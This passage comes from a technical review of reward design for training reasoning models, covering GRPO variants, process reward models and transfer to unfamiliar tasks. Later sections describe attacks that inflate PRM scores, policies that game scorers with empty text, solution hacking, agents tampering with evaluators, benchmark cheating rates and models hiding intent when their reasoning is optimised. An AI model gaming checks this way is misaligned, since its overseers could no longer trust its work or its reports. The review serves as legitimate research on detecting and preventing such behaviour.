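| Answer and truncation, by changed answers | 33.0% | 34.2% | 350 |
| Answer and truncation, by changed probabilities | 32.5% | 34.2% | 316 |
| Answer and inserted errors | 34.5% | 43.0% | 754 |
| Answer and scrambling | 34.5% | 46.8% | 1,762 |

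Answer-only training raised accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles by almost five points, and the scrambling bonus added five more without changing accuracy on familiar ones. The policies trained with the two truncation rewards solved nearly as many familiar puzzles as the answer-only policy but did worse than the untrained model on unfamiliar ones. They had learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, so their answers were partly guesses and changed easily when the program truncated the reasoning. Only about 30% of their responses explicitly derived the answer, compared with 74% with the scrambling bonus.

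The scrambling reward's five-point advantage in the table comes from a test with 100 questions for each unfamiliar puzzle type, and it shrank in a larger test. With 500 questions each, the scrambling reward scored 44.9% and the answer-only reward 43.6%. After training on the number grids alone, the scores were 45.0% and 39.2%, but after training on five types of game, they were 41.0% and 40.8%. With a twelve-billion-parameter model, they were 58.4% and 56.4%. The scrambling reward scored higher every time, so the benefit is probably real, but one or two points is a safer estimate than five. The gap was smallest with the most varied training set, which suggests that varied training data and the scrambling reward provide some of the same benefit.

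Training changed other behaviour as well. When a planted hint led the model to a wrong answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of cases with the scrambling reward and 18.8% with the answer-only reward. But its sycophancy score, which measures how readily it goes along with hints, rose from 0.139 to 0.218, and it refused unanswerable questions less often on all three tests of refusal. A benchmark of puzzle accuracy would not detect either problem. Yu and colleagues suspect that a model that relies more on its reasoning also carries more of that reasoning's mistakes into its answer.

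### Changing the reward and the data separately

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of a process reward with that of different training data on abductive reasoning, which means finding the explanation that best fits some evidence. In one test question, Brad gazes into a fountain and then walks away whistling happily, and the model must choose whether he wished on a shooting star or with a penny. A model trained with an answer-only reward chose the star and made up a reflection in the water to support this. The process-trained model identified that he was looking at a fountain and chose the penny.

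The reward is the average of three scores. The correctness score is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The coverage score is the share of details in the question that the reasoning accounts for. The direction score is 1 if the model reasons from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it does both. A 120-billion-parameter language model judges coverage and direction. A right answer with no credit for reasoning earns 0.33, and a wrong answer with full credit for reasoning earns 0.67, so the reward depends heavily on the judge.

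The training set had only 2,400 examples, 480 of which were set aside for validation. In some examples the model had to choose between explanations, and in others it had to write one, such as the hidden rule that turns one list of numbers into another. The 11 test sets covered commonsense stories, murder mysteries, medical diagnosis, debugging and a few tasks that are not abductive. The main results cover only these test sets, so they show whether transfer improved but not how accuracy changed on the kinds of task used in training. In the test closest to the training data, the model had to identify the effect of an event, whereas in training it had to identify the cause. On this test, the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 84.4% before training, 86.8% after training with the answer-only reward and 88.8% after training with the process reward.

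Across four models of four to eight billion parameters, answer-only training raised average accuracy by 4.7 points over the untrained models, and the process reward added another 2.7 points. Every model scored higher with the process reward than with answer-only training on all 11 test sets. These 44 comparisons are not fully independent, because each model's scores on all 11 tests come from the same pair of training runs.

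For two of the models, Salimi and colleagues also ran answer-only training on a similar number of general reasoning questions. The table gives the change in average accuracy on the 11 tests.

| Training data and reward | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| General reasoning, answer only | −0.8 | −1.7 |
| Abductive, answer only | +5.9 | +3.8 |
| Abductive, answer and coverage | +6.4 | +4.3 |
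| Abductive, answer and direction | +6.3 | +3.9 |
| Abductive, all three scores | +8.2 | +7.3 |

The answer-only reward lowered transfer with one dataset and raised it with the other. Qwen3-4B gained 9.0 points from the top row to the bottom, and the change of data accounts for three quarters of that gain. It accounts for about three fifths of the DeepSeek model's gain. Coverage or direction alone added half a point or less, which could easily be chance. Together they added 2.2 and 3.5 points.

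The advantage of training on abductive data also appears on the four tests that Salimi and colleagues included as non-abductive controls. On these, Qwen3-4B averaged 48.4% before training, 45.7% after answer-only training on general questions and 52.8% after answer-only training on abductive ones. So although most of the tests involve explaining evidence, their similarity to the abductive training data doesn't fully explain the advantage.

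Mixing types of abductive question also helped. With the full process reward, Qwen3-4B gained 5.4 points when it trained only on writing explanations, 4.5 when it trained only on choosing or judging them, and 8.2 when it trained on both. For that model, using both types of question improved results more than adding the process scores did.

### When a good method disappears on harder questions

The abductive results don't explain why a different training set helps. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows one way it can help, using a task that reveals how the model solves a problem. The model is given an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and it must find inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the average of itself and the next digit, rounded down, and the last digit is averaged with the first.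 Both 24 and 33 give 33, so an output can have several right answers.

A model can *derive* an input by working backwards through the function, or *enumerate* by guessing whole strings and checking them. Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 50,000 problems from 18 such functions. Each problem gave an output of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. The reward scored the answers and format but not the method. Each test used 1,024 new problems. A language model classified the reasoning, and its labels matched human labels for 96 of 100 responses.

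On new functions of the same kind, the trained model answered about 91% correctly and derived its solutions 85% of the time. Its reasoning was sound, so it was not exploiting the reward. Four harder tests asked for three to six inputs, gave outputs of six to ten digits, did both, or used functions that change the length of the string. Accuracy stayed above 80% on the test that only asked for more inputs. On the other three, the model derived its solutions less than half the time, and its accuracy fell to 6% when the functions changed the string's length. In most failures, the model kept trying strings until it ran out of tokens.

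The method seems to be set early. A simple classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a response would use derivation or enumeration, before the model had written any reasoning about the function.

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones based on functions that have exactly one input for each output, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to every digit. They left the reward unchanged. The new problems were not clearly harder and looked less like the tests, because they asked for only one answer. The table shows averages over three runs on functions that change the string's length.

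| Training problems | Solutions derived | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several valid inputs | 48.3% | 5.3% |
| Half with one valid input | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The new data improved transfer without lowering accuracy on familiar problems, which stayed at about 91% to 92%. It almost completely restored the better method, working backwards, but restored much less of the accuracy. Even when the model worked backwards, it still got nearly four fifths of these transfer problems wrong, often through arithmetic errors. When three quarters of the training problems had a single valid input, the model derived its solutions even more often but was less accurate, because it had practised less at finding several answers.

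The α and β theorem suggests why the change of data worked. For a five-digit string with only one valid input, a guess succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. When many inputs are valid, guessing succeeds more often, so the reward separates guessing from working out the answer less sharply. Pang and Wang show that with large groups, GRPO's average update credits each token with the change it makes to the probability of success, which is the quantity Jia and colleagues recommend as a step label. Working out a digit from an equation raises that probability much more than guessing one. Like the proof about easy examples, this means that the choice of questions can teach a model a method that the reward does not check for.

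Extra variety alone did not improve transfer when Pang and Wang added more functions with several valid inputs, matching the number in the mixed set. The model did derive answers more often when they added rules about which digits it could use, and when they cut the response limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, but neither change matched the mixed data in overall accuracy. The tight limit discouraged enumeration here because enumeration took longer than derivation. In the C-GRPO experiments a tight limit seems to have favoured guessing, so a designer has to know which method takes longer before using a limit this way.

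These results come from one main model. Pang and Wang chose it because a Llama model reached only 27.1% on familiar problems and a newer Qwen model reached 97.8% after 20 steps, which left little to study. They also didn't train with a process reward, which might have produced the same improvement on the original data. Still, the experiment shows that a collapse on unfamiliar questions doesn't have to be caused by reward hacking or the answer-only reward.

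### Changing the baseline or the training method

The algorithm can also affect transfer, even if the reward and the data stay the same. With graded scores, GRPO can reinforce wrong answers. For example, the four wrong library rollouts had totals of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and GRPO would reinforce the first two.

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, prevent this with a floor under the group mean $\mu$:

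$$b = \max(R_{\min}, \mu), \qquad A_i = r_i - b,$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward that counts as correct. If $R_{\min}$ is 1, the four library rollouts get advantages of −0.7, −0.8, −0.9 and −1. All become less likely, and the worst one loses most. Once the group's average rises above the floor, the method works like GRPO and correct answers compete with one another. CoRPO adds no process score and needs no new labels.

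Garg and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of candidate solutions on a four-point scale, using separate runs for mathematics and code. CoRPO did better than GRPO on mathematics after training on code, and on code after training on mathematics. Garg and colleagues argue that GRPO updates too aggressively when a small group scores below the policy's true average by chance, which happens about half the time. They say CoRPO can transfer better even where GRPO does better on the training task. That would be a trade-off caused by the algorithm, but it arises with graded scores, so it matters less for a plain check of right and wrong than for process rewards like the one in *CEDAR-GRPO*, where a wrong answer can earn two thirds of the maximum.

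*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own right answers, as expert iteration did in the early mathematics comparisons. In each problem, the model must take a range of whole numbers, apply several filters and transformations, and compute a result such as a count or a median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of up to 100 problems and tested it on new problems of the same kind and on harder ones with wider ranges and more steps.

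Two control runs used GRPO with rewards that ignored correctness. One gave 0 or 1 at random, and the other rewarded any response that stated a final answer before reaching the token limit. The figures for these controls and the untrained model come from single runs, and the other figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Familiar problems | Harder problems | Responses cut off on harder problems |
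|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 25.0% | 13.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 22.0% | 7.5% |
| GRPO, format only | 63.7% | 27.0% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers, mixed problems | 69.6% | 27.3% | 12.2% |
| GRPO, right answers, easy problems | 74.3% | 33.8% | 26.2% |
| GRPO, right answers, mixed problems | 78.8% | 30.8% | 47.5% |

Rewarding correctness clearly mattered on familiar problems, where both control rewards left the model below its starting score. These scores were measured with the model always choosing its most likely next token. When it sampled at random, as it does in training, the format-only reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than half of the gain from GRPO with a reward for right answers. Researchers who measure only sampled accuracy could therefore mistake better formatting for better reasoning. A format-only run would have made the large gains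 in *Evidence-RL* easier to interpret, particularly on benchmarks where the untrained model scored surprisingly low.

### Scores distorted by cut-off responses

In the last two rows of Chaudhry's results, training on mixed problems instead of easy ones raised accuracy on familiar problems by 4.4 points and lowered it on harder problems by 3.0. The drop may partly reflect the token limit rather than a trade-off between the two. Every run had a limit of 4,352 tokens, and a response that reached it scored 0. GRPO made responses longer, so on the harder test the limit cut off nearly half of the responses from the model trained on mixed problems.

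Its accuracy was between 30.8%, if every response affected by the limit would have been wrong, and 78.3%, if every one would have been right. The same range for the model trained on easy problems is 33.8% to 60.0%. Because the ranges overlap, the true ranking is uncertain, and Chaudhry draws no conclusions from the harder test. On familiar problems the limit affected fewer responses, and GRPO still beat fine-tuning under the least favourable assumption about them.

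Discarding the cut-off responses would probably skew the test toward easier problems. A better test would raise the token limit until few responses reach it, or report accuracy at several limits. A few thousand more tokens might let a model finish a sound calculation it is halfway through, but would be unlikely to help one that is trying ten-digit strings one by one, as in Pang and Wang's experiment. Accuracy at a single limit doesn't distinguish the two cases.

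### Reward, data or algorithm

The table lists the changes in accuracy on datasets the model was not trained on. These changes are not directly comparable because the tests differ in difficulty and in how much room they leave for improvement.

| Change | Source | Effect on unfamiliar data, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: add dependence on the image | *Evidence-RL* | +12.6, or +9.2 without MMMU |
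| Reward: add the scrambling bonus | Yu and colleagues | +5.0 on the small test, +1.3 on the large one |
| Reward: add coverage and direction | Salimi and colleagues | +2.2 and +3.5 |
| Data: abductive instead of general questions | Salimi and colleagues | +6.7 and +5.5 |
| Data: add problems with one valid input | Pang and Wang | +16.4 on the largest shift |
| Algorithm: GRPO instead of fine-tuning on right answers | Chaudhry | +3.0 to +8.3, with many responses cut off |

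An answer-only reward can improve accuracy on unfamiliar tasks, as Yu and colleagues found with puzzles and Salimi and colleagues found with explanation tasks. In two cases, though, it left models worse than before training. One was the image comparison, where the drop depends on a single benchmark and a doubtful baseline. In the other, Salimi and colleagues used general reasoning questions, and the drop became a gain when they changed the questions.

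In the experiments by Salimi and colleagues, the data account for most of the difference, but the estimate of 60% to 75% comes from two small models and should not be applied to other tasks. Yu and colleagues also varied both the data and the reward, and neither clearly had the larger effect. On their small test, changing the training puzzles moved the answer-only score by up to 2.6 points, while the scrambling bonus added between 0.2 and 5.8 points, depending on the puzzles. Pang and Wang kept the reward fixed, and new questions alone more than quadrupled accuracy on the largest shift.

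Leaving aside the image comparison, process and evidence rewards can still reasonably be expected to add one to four points, about the same as in the mathematics comparisons. They don't ensure transfer by themselves, because both truncation rewards kept accuracy on familiar problems but lost transfer. The algorithm's contribution is the least certain. GRPO clearly beat imitation of right answers on familiar problems, but the cut-off responses make it unclear how much of that lead carried over. A team that sees good accuracy on familiar problems but poor transfer should first check for cut-off responses, then look for training questions on which the shortcut fails, and only then pay for a judge of the reasoning.

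## Attacks on reward scorers and audits of released models

A team that uses a judge to score reasoning can attack the judge before training a policy on it, by searching for bad reasoning that scores well. This search takes far less computing power than a training run, but it doesn't show how often a policy would discover the same flaws. Other researchers inspect finished models for shortcuts. These audits can show what a model does, but not which reward caused the behavior.

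### Three tests of process reward models

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two families of mathematics PRMs. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success after each step, so Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for the whole solution. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM looks for the first mistake, so they used its lowest step score. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

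They began by having a language model edit existing solutions or their questions. Some edits changed only the wording, and others damaged the reasoning or its link to the question. In one question, a man walks to work and back, 3 miles each way, five times a week. The edit changed the distance to 8 miles and the number of round trips to seven but left the old numbers in the solution. The table gives the average change in score for the seven-billion-parameter version of each PRM.

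| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording did not affect either PRM's scores, which is correct. Qwen usually detected changed numbers, but neither PRM lowered its score much when the solution belonged to a different question. Tiwari and colleagues also write that Skywork reliably penalises unrelated questions, with a typical fall of about 0.8, but this is inconsistent with an average fall of 0.20. Some of the small falls may be reasonable, since an unfounded assumption does no harm if no later step uses it.

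Next they took flawed solutions to eight AIME problems and used the PRM's gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of all eight. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the scores of solutions to eight new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. These tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The larger Skywork PRM was much harder to fool, and its scores on new problems rose from 0.32 to at most 0.39. The search failed against Qwen, where the best 100 tokens lowered the score.

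Finally, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on the 2024 AIME, using the PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, which announced that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so a scorer designed to detect mistakes does not penalize it. The gradient search missed this weakness because it only added text to full solutions, so a scorer that withstands one kind of attack may still fail in training.

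To find out what the Skywork policy had learned, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to the 2025 AIME without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score of the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. The wording therefore accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it can hardly come from better mathematics, because accuracy barely changed.

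Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered their scores by only 0.02 on average. Apparently, style can have little effect on how a PRM scores ordinary text, yet a policy can still learn a style that the PRM rewards. A designer who checks a scorer only on existing solutions could easily miss this. The two measurements used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, which may explain part of the difference.

### What a correct answer would and wouldn't fix

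These runs are strong evidence against using a PRM's score as the whole reward, and they support DeepSeek's concern about exploitation. They are weaker evidence that the PRM harmed the policy's mathematics. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3% accuracy is one problem, and a policy this weak had little ability to lose. An answer-only reward would probably have given it almost no signal either, but Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy that way.

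They recommend combining process scores with a check of the answer, but did not test this. Requiring a right answer would make the empty opening sentence worthless. It would not stop the policy from adopting the style that Skywork scores highly in solutions that were already right, because when every answer in a group is right, the PRM score alone determines which solutions are reinforced.

On hard problems, it matters a great deal whether the designer multiplies the PRM score by the answer score or adds the two. Multiplying gives no signal from a group without a right answer, while adding lets the PRM alone direct the update for that group. Nearly every group from this policy on the AIME would have lacked a right answer, so adding an answer score to the PRM score would have changed very little.

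The rule for combining step scores into one number also determines which hacks work. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, edited correct solutions to school word problems to make the answers wrong, and counted an exploit whenever the score still rose. With the same Qwen PRM, they found 44 exploits that padded the solution with confident "verification" steps when the score was the average over steps, but only one when it was the lowest step score. The largest gain under averaging was 0.29.

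The reason is simple arithmetic. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar{u}$ changes the overall average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}(\bar{u}-\bar{r}).$$

Suppose a PRM gives the five steps of library rollout C scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.6. Adding five empty checks scored at 0.9 each would raise the average to 0.75 but leave the lowest score at 0.1. Using the lowest score as the reward favors short responses instead, because extra steps can lower that score but never raise it. A policy then does best by writing little, as the one-sentence policy did. Skywork uses the last step's score, so a policy gains by putting "Therefore" and "Thus" at the end.

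Designers can repair a scorer once they know an attack. Shihab and Afrin trained the Qwen PRM to score the exploits below the originals, then attacked it again from scratch. In one such run, the number of exploits fell from 44 to 1, and the PRM still ranked ordinary solutions correctly. But they also prove that repairing most of the known weaknesses does not limit how severe the worst remaining one can be. In an artificial example with 576 possible weaknesses, they repaired 96%, and the worst one left was still 62% as severe as the original worst. Their search covered only five kinds of edit, while a policy in training can try anything it can write.

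### Scoring on mathematics without reasoning

An answer check doesn't score style, but a policy can sometimes pass it by guessing. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, measured how often guessing would succeed on the roughly 7,400 training problems in MATH whose answers they could extract. A policy that always answered "2" would be right on 2.69% of them. Wang and colleagues also report that picking at random among the ten most common answers scores 20.6%. However, picking at random cannot be expected to beat always giving the most common answer, so 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

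That is still enough for a guesser to earn some reward. If a policy guesses uniformly at random among the ten, each guess has a one in ten chance of being right on those problems, and a group of 16 guesses will include a right one 81% of the time, so the policy would earn at least one reward on about a sixth of all the problems.

Wang and colleagues class 56% of the problems as having "bounded" answers. This makes guessing seem more effective than it is, because the class includes every whole number from −100 to 100, and for most of that range a random guess succeeds once in 200 attempts. A policy that knew only the type of each answer would score about 1.5% across all the problems by guessing. Bounded answers are more common among the easiest problems (69%) than the hardest (46%), so guessing works best on the problems that a weak policy learns from first.

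Multiple-choice questions are much more exposed to lucky guesses. Suppose a policy reasons its way to the right answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks one of four options at random. The policy is right 32.5% of the time, and more than two thirds of its right answers are guesses. In the α and β theorem, α is 1 and β is 0.25. The average advantage is +1.44 for sound reasoning and −0.16 for guessing. Training therefore still favours reasoning, although the lucky guesses make the signal noisier.

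Wang and colleagues object to the size of the reward for rare success. If one rollout in 16 is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.87, although on a four-option question even a random guesser would expect four right answers. Their correction, SignBalance, gives every right answer the same advantage and shares out an equal total penalty among the wrong ones. With $n^+$ right and $n^-$ wrong answers,

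$$A^+ = 1, \qquad A^- = -\frac{n^+}{n^-}.$$

| Right answers in a group of 16 | GRPO, right and wrong | SignBalance, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 and −0.26 | +1 and −0.07 |
| 8 | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 and −3.87 | +1 and −15 |

These are GRPO's advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$. SignBalance therefore only changes how much each question counts, with less weight on questions the policy usually fails and more on those it usually solves. Within a group, a guess and a derivation that reach the same answer still get the same advantage. On questions where right answers are rare, the formula shrinks the advantages of lucky guesses and correct reasoning by the same factor, so it does not remove the lucky component from the update, as Wang and colleagues argue it does.

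A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on MATH averaged 34.2% across eight benchmarks with GRPO, 36.3% with DAPO and 36.6% with SignBalance. Compared with GRPO, SignBalance raised the SAT mathematics score from 65.6% to 71.9%, although this is a gain of only four questions out of 64. On MATH-500, where answers are hard to guess, the score fell from 56.6% to 53.6%. A three-billion-parameter model gained one point on average and lost nothing on MATH-500.

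Less guessing probably does not explain the gains. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the GRPO-trained model correctly works out that the largest factor is 18,107 and then picks the letter for 121. They read this as a guessing habit, but the training problems asked for worked answers rather than letters, so the model may just be bad at matching an answer to its option. They acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reasoning improved. A designer worried about guessing could address it more directly by removing the answer options or choosing questions with answers that are hard to guess.

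### Guess and check on hard science questions

Stronger models have better shortcuts than guessing a popular number. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *solution hacking*, in which a solution replaces an essential step with a search, a guess or a remembered result. In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It remembered thallium sulphate and confirmed that it matched, but never calculated the percentage for other thallium salts.

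The study covered 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set written to be hard for experts. A panel of language models flagged 28.3% of the olympiad solutions and 37.4% of the exam solutions as hacked, compared with 2.2% for easy textbook problems. These rates include solutions with wrong answers. Among solutions with right answers, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the study.

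Some flagged solutions are sound. One problem gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes that multiply to it. A model estimated the primes' size from the number's sixth root, tested numbers nearby and found all six. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves the answer correct. The solution is therefore worth rewarding if the goal is for the model to solve problems rather than to demonstrate a particular skill.

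The panel also makes many mistakes. It agreed with experts with doctorates on 75% of the 300 solutions they labelled, missing 39% of the hacks and wrongly flagging 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues therefore call all their rates lower bounds. This holds for the expert sample, where 35% of the solutions were hacks, but a panel with these error rates would overstate any true share below about 30%, because false alarms matter more when hacks are rarer. The sample was deliberately chosen to include many suspicious solutions, which probably raised the number of false alarms, so the direction of the error for any one model is uncertain.

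Checking individual steps would not catch these shortcuts. A step checker that Ren and colleagues tried passed 15% of the hacked solutions and flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips. (They give its precision as about 42%, though those two rates imply about 60%.) A search for primes can be free of errors, which leaves a PRM trained to find mistakes with nothing to penalise. A marking scheme for each problem, like the rubrics that Mang and colleagues used, can specify which step the solution must establish.

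Instructions changed the models' behaviour without training. The strictest version required three models to commit to a method in advance, label each key step as derived or guessed, and decline to answer if any was a guess. The share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of solutions that were both correct and clean fell from 34.7% to 31.3%, so about two fifths of the lost accuracy came from solutions that the panel had considered sound. A milder version, which allowed searches if the model explained why they were complete, cut hacking to 12.6% and left the share of correct and clean solutions almost unchanged at 35.1%.

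Ren and colleagues conjecture that answer-only training teaches models to hack, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and giving up never does. This is plausible under GRPO, because in a group of responses without a sound solution, only lucky guesses have a positive advantage. But they trained no models, and they say they are not claiming a cause. Their comparison of successive releases doesn't clearly support the conjecture either. Hacking fell from 49.5% to 37.0% over three GPT versions and from 20.7% to 13.4% over three Gemini versions, while for Claude Opus it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% and then rose to 35.2%. The importance of answer-based rewards may have changed between releases, as may other things about the models.

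One suggestion is to penalise the process in training as well as check the outcome. But any reward for visible reasoning risks making that reasoning a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that optimising the reasoning directly can lead a model to hide its intent.

### Cheating rates of released models

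Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, publishes ratings of released models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its benchmarks runs models as agents in 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat to get a good score. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the rates differ widely.

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
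|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large gaps are more informative than the small ones. If each scenario counts equally, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others has a rate of 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for a rate above 50%.

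The rates also depend on which opportunities to cheat a benchmark offers. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave agents chances to skip a verification step, to infer an answer from nearby metadata, and to tamper with the functions that evaluate their work. A model might resist one of these and not another. On CheatBench, a similar benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate of any model, at 11%, and Grok had a rate of 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Both benchmarks show a large gap between these two models, but they give different cheating rates for each.

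TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn this behaviour in training, when passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model did the task. The rates cannot support the conclusion that OpenAI used a better reward than Google DeepMind, because the developers have not disclosed the rewards they used for these models. Outsiders therefore cannot compare models trained on answers alone with those whose reasoning also earned a score.

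Even with that information, the reward would be only one of many differences. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers of frontier models work to prevent reward hacking during training and to reduce it in the models they release. A low rate of reward hacking could come from a process reward, from an answer-only reward whose tests had few loopholes, or from later training that discouraged cheating. The quality of the tests may matter a good deal. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could get near-perfect scores on most of ten popular benchmarks without solving a task. Training on checks like those would reward cheating no matter how carefully the designer weighted the reasoning.

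The trend over time is also hard to attribute to the reward. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, concluded in September that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do so in more sophisticated ways. But Gray Swan found low rates of cheating in the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models, so highly capable models do not necessarily cheat often, at least in its scenarios. To learn how much the reward contributes, a developer would have to train the same model twice, changing only the reward, and test both versions in the same scenarios.

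## Experiments with combined and staged rewards

A team that has both an answer check and a process score has to combine them into one training update, and the formula it chooses affects how much the process score helps. Tan and colleagues gained far more from a judge's scores when they used them only to rank correct answers than when they multiplied them by the answer score. A team can also change the formula during training, for example by rewarding intermediate steps at first and only final answers later.

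### Sums, gates and tie-breaks

Let $a_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ has the right answer and 0 otherwise, let $p_i$ be its process score between 0 and 1, and let $w$ be the weight on the process score. A weighted sum adds the two:

$$r_i = a_i + w\,p_i.$$

A gate counts the process score only when the answer is right:

$$r_i = a_i\,(1 + w\,p_i).$$

A tie-break normalises the answer scores by themselves and then compares right answers with one another:

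$$A_i = \frac{a_i-\mu_a}{\sigma_a} + w\,a_i\,\frac{p_i-\mu_R}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answer scores in the group, and $\mu_R$ and $\sigma_R$ are those of the process scores among its right answers. The table applies each formula to the four library rollouts with $w = 0.5$.

| Rollout | Answer, process | Answer only | Sum | Gate | Tie-break |
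|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound and right | 1, 1 | +1 | +1.29 | +1.28 | +1.5 |
| B: right by luck | 1, 0.2 | +1 | +0.62 | +0.68 | +0.5 |
| C: sound start, wrong sum | 0, 0.6 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.98 | −1 |
| D: unrelated figure | 0, 0 | −1 | −1.21 | −0.98 | −1 |

Only the sum scores C and D differently, so only the sum can teach the policy anything from a good start that led to a wrong answer. It also carries the most risk, because a large enough weight makes training reinforce C despite its wrong answer, which the gate and the tie-break can never do. The gate and the tie-break differ in how strongly they can penalize a lucky right answer such as B. With the tie-break, B's advantage turns negative at weights above 1 and falls below C's at weights above 2. With the gate, B's advantage never falls below C's, and it turns negative only at weights above 5 because the gate raises the scores of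 both right answers.

Some rewards mix these forms. *Evidence-RL*, for example, gates most of its evidence score but adds a small ungated part, so a wrong answer could outscore a right one.

### When the weight cancels

The weight on the process score made no difference to the four wrong library rollouts, and the same happens whenever every answer in a group earns the same score $c$. With a weighted sum, rollout $i$ earns $c + w p_i$, so the group mean is $c + w\bar{p}$ and the standard deviation is $w\sigma_p$. The advantage is

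$$A_i = \frac{w\,(p_i-\bar{p})}{w\,\sigma_p} = \frac{p_i-\bar{p}}{\sigma_p}.$$

The weight cancels out, so a bonus of 0.01 moves the policy as far as a bonus of 1. The size of the differences in $p_i$ doesn't matter either. If a judge gives two rollouts 0.90 and two 0.91, GRPO turns those scores into advantages of −1 and +1, even if the gap is only noise in the judge's scoring.

Each formula behaves differently in groups like these.

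| Method | All answers right | All answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, normalised as one total | Process score at full strength | Process score at full strength |
| Gate | Process score at full strength | No signal |
| Tie-break among right answers | Process score at weight $w$ | No signal |
| Separate normalisation of each score | Process score at weight $w$ | Process score at weight $w$ |

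The balance between the answer reward and the process score can therefore shift during training even when the weight is fixed. In groups of eight, a policy that solves a question half the time gets all eight answers right in 0.4% of groups. This rises to 43% at a success rate of 90% and 66% at 95%. With a gated reward, training is driven mostly by answers at the start and mostly by the process score at the end. If the judge has a weakness, the policy will encounter it mainly late in training, when the policy is most able to exploit it.

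Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, add the process score after GRPO has normalised the answer score, so the process score's weight still has an effect. Their method, PROGRS, also takes each wrong answer's process score and subtracts the average for the wrong answers in its group. This stops fluent but wrong solutions from earning a bonus on average, while still ranking them against one another. In one example, a solution assumed without proof that four variables were equal and got the wrong maximum. Its process score was 0.736, but the wrong answers in its group averaged 0.643, so its bonus was only 0.093 before weighting.

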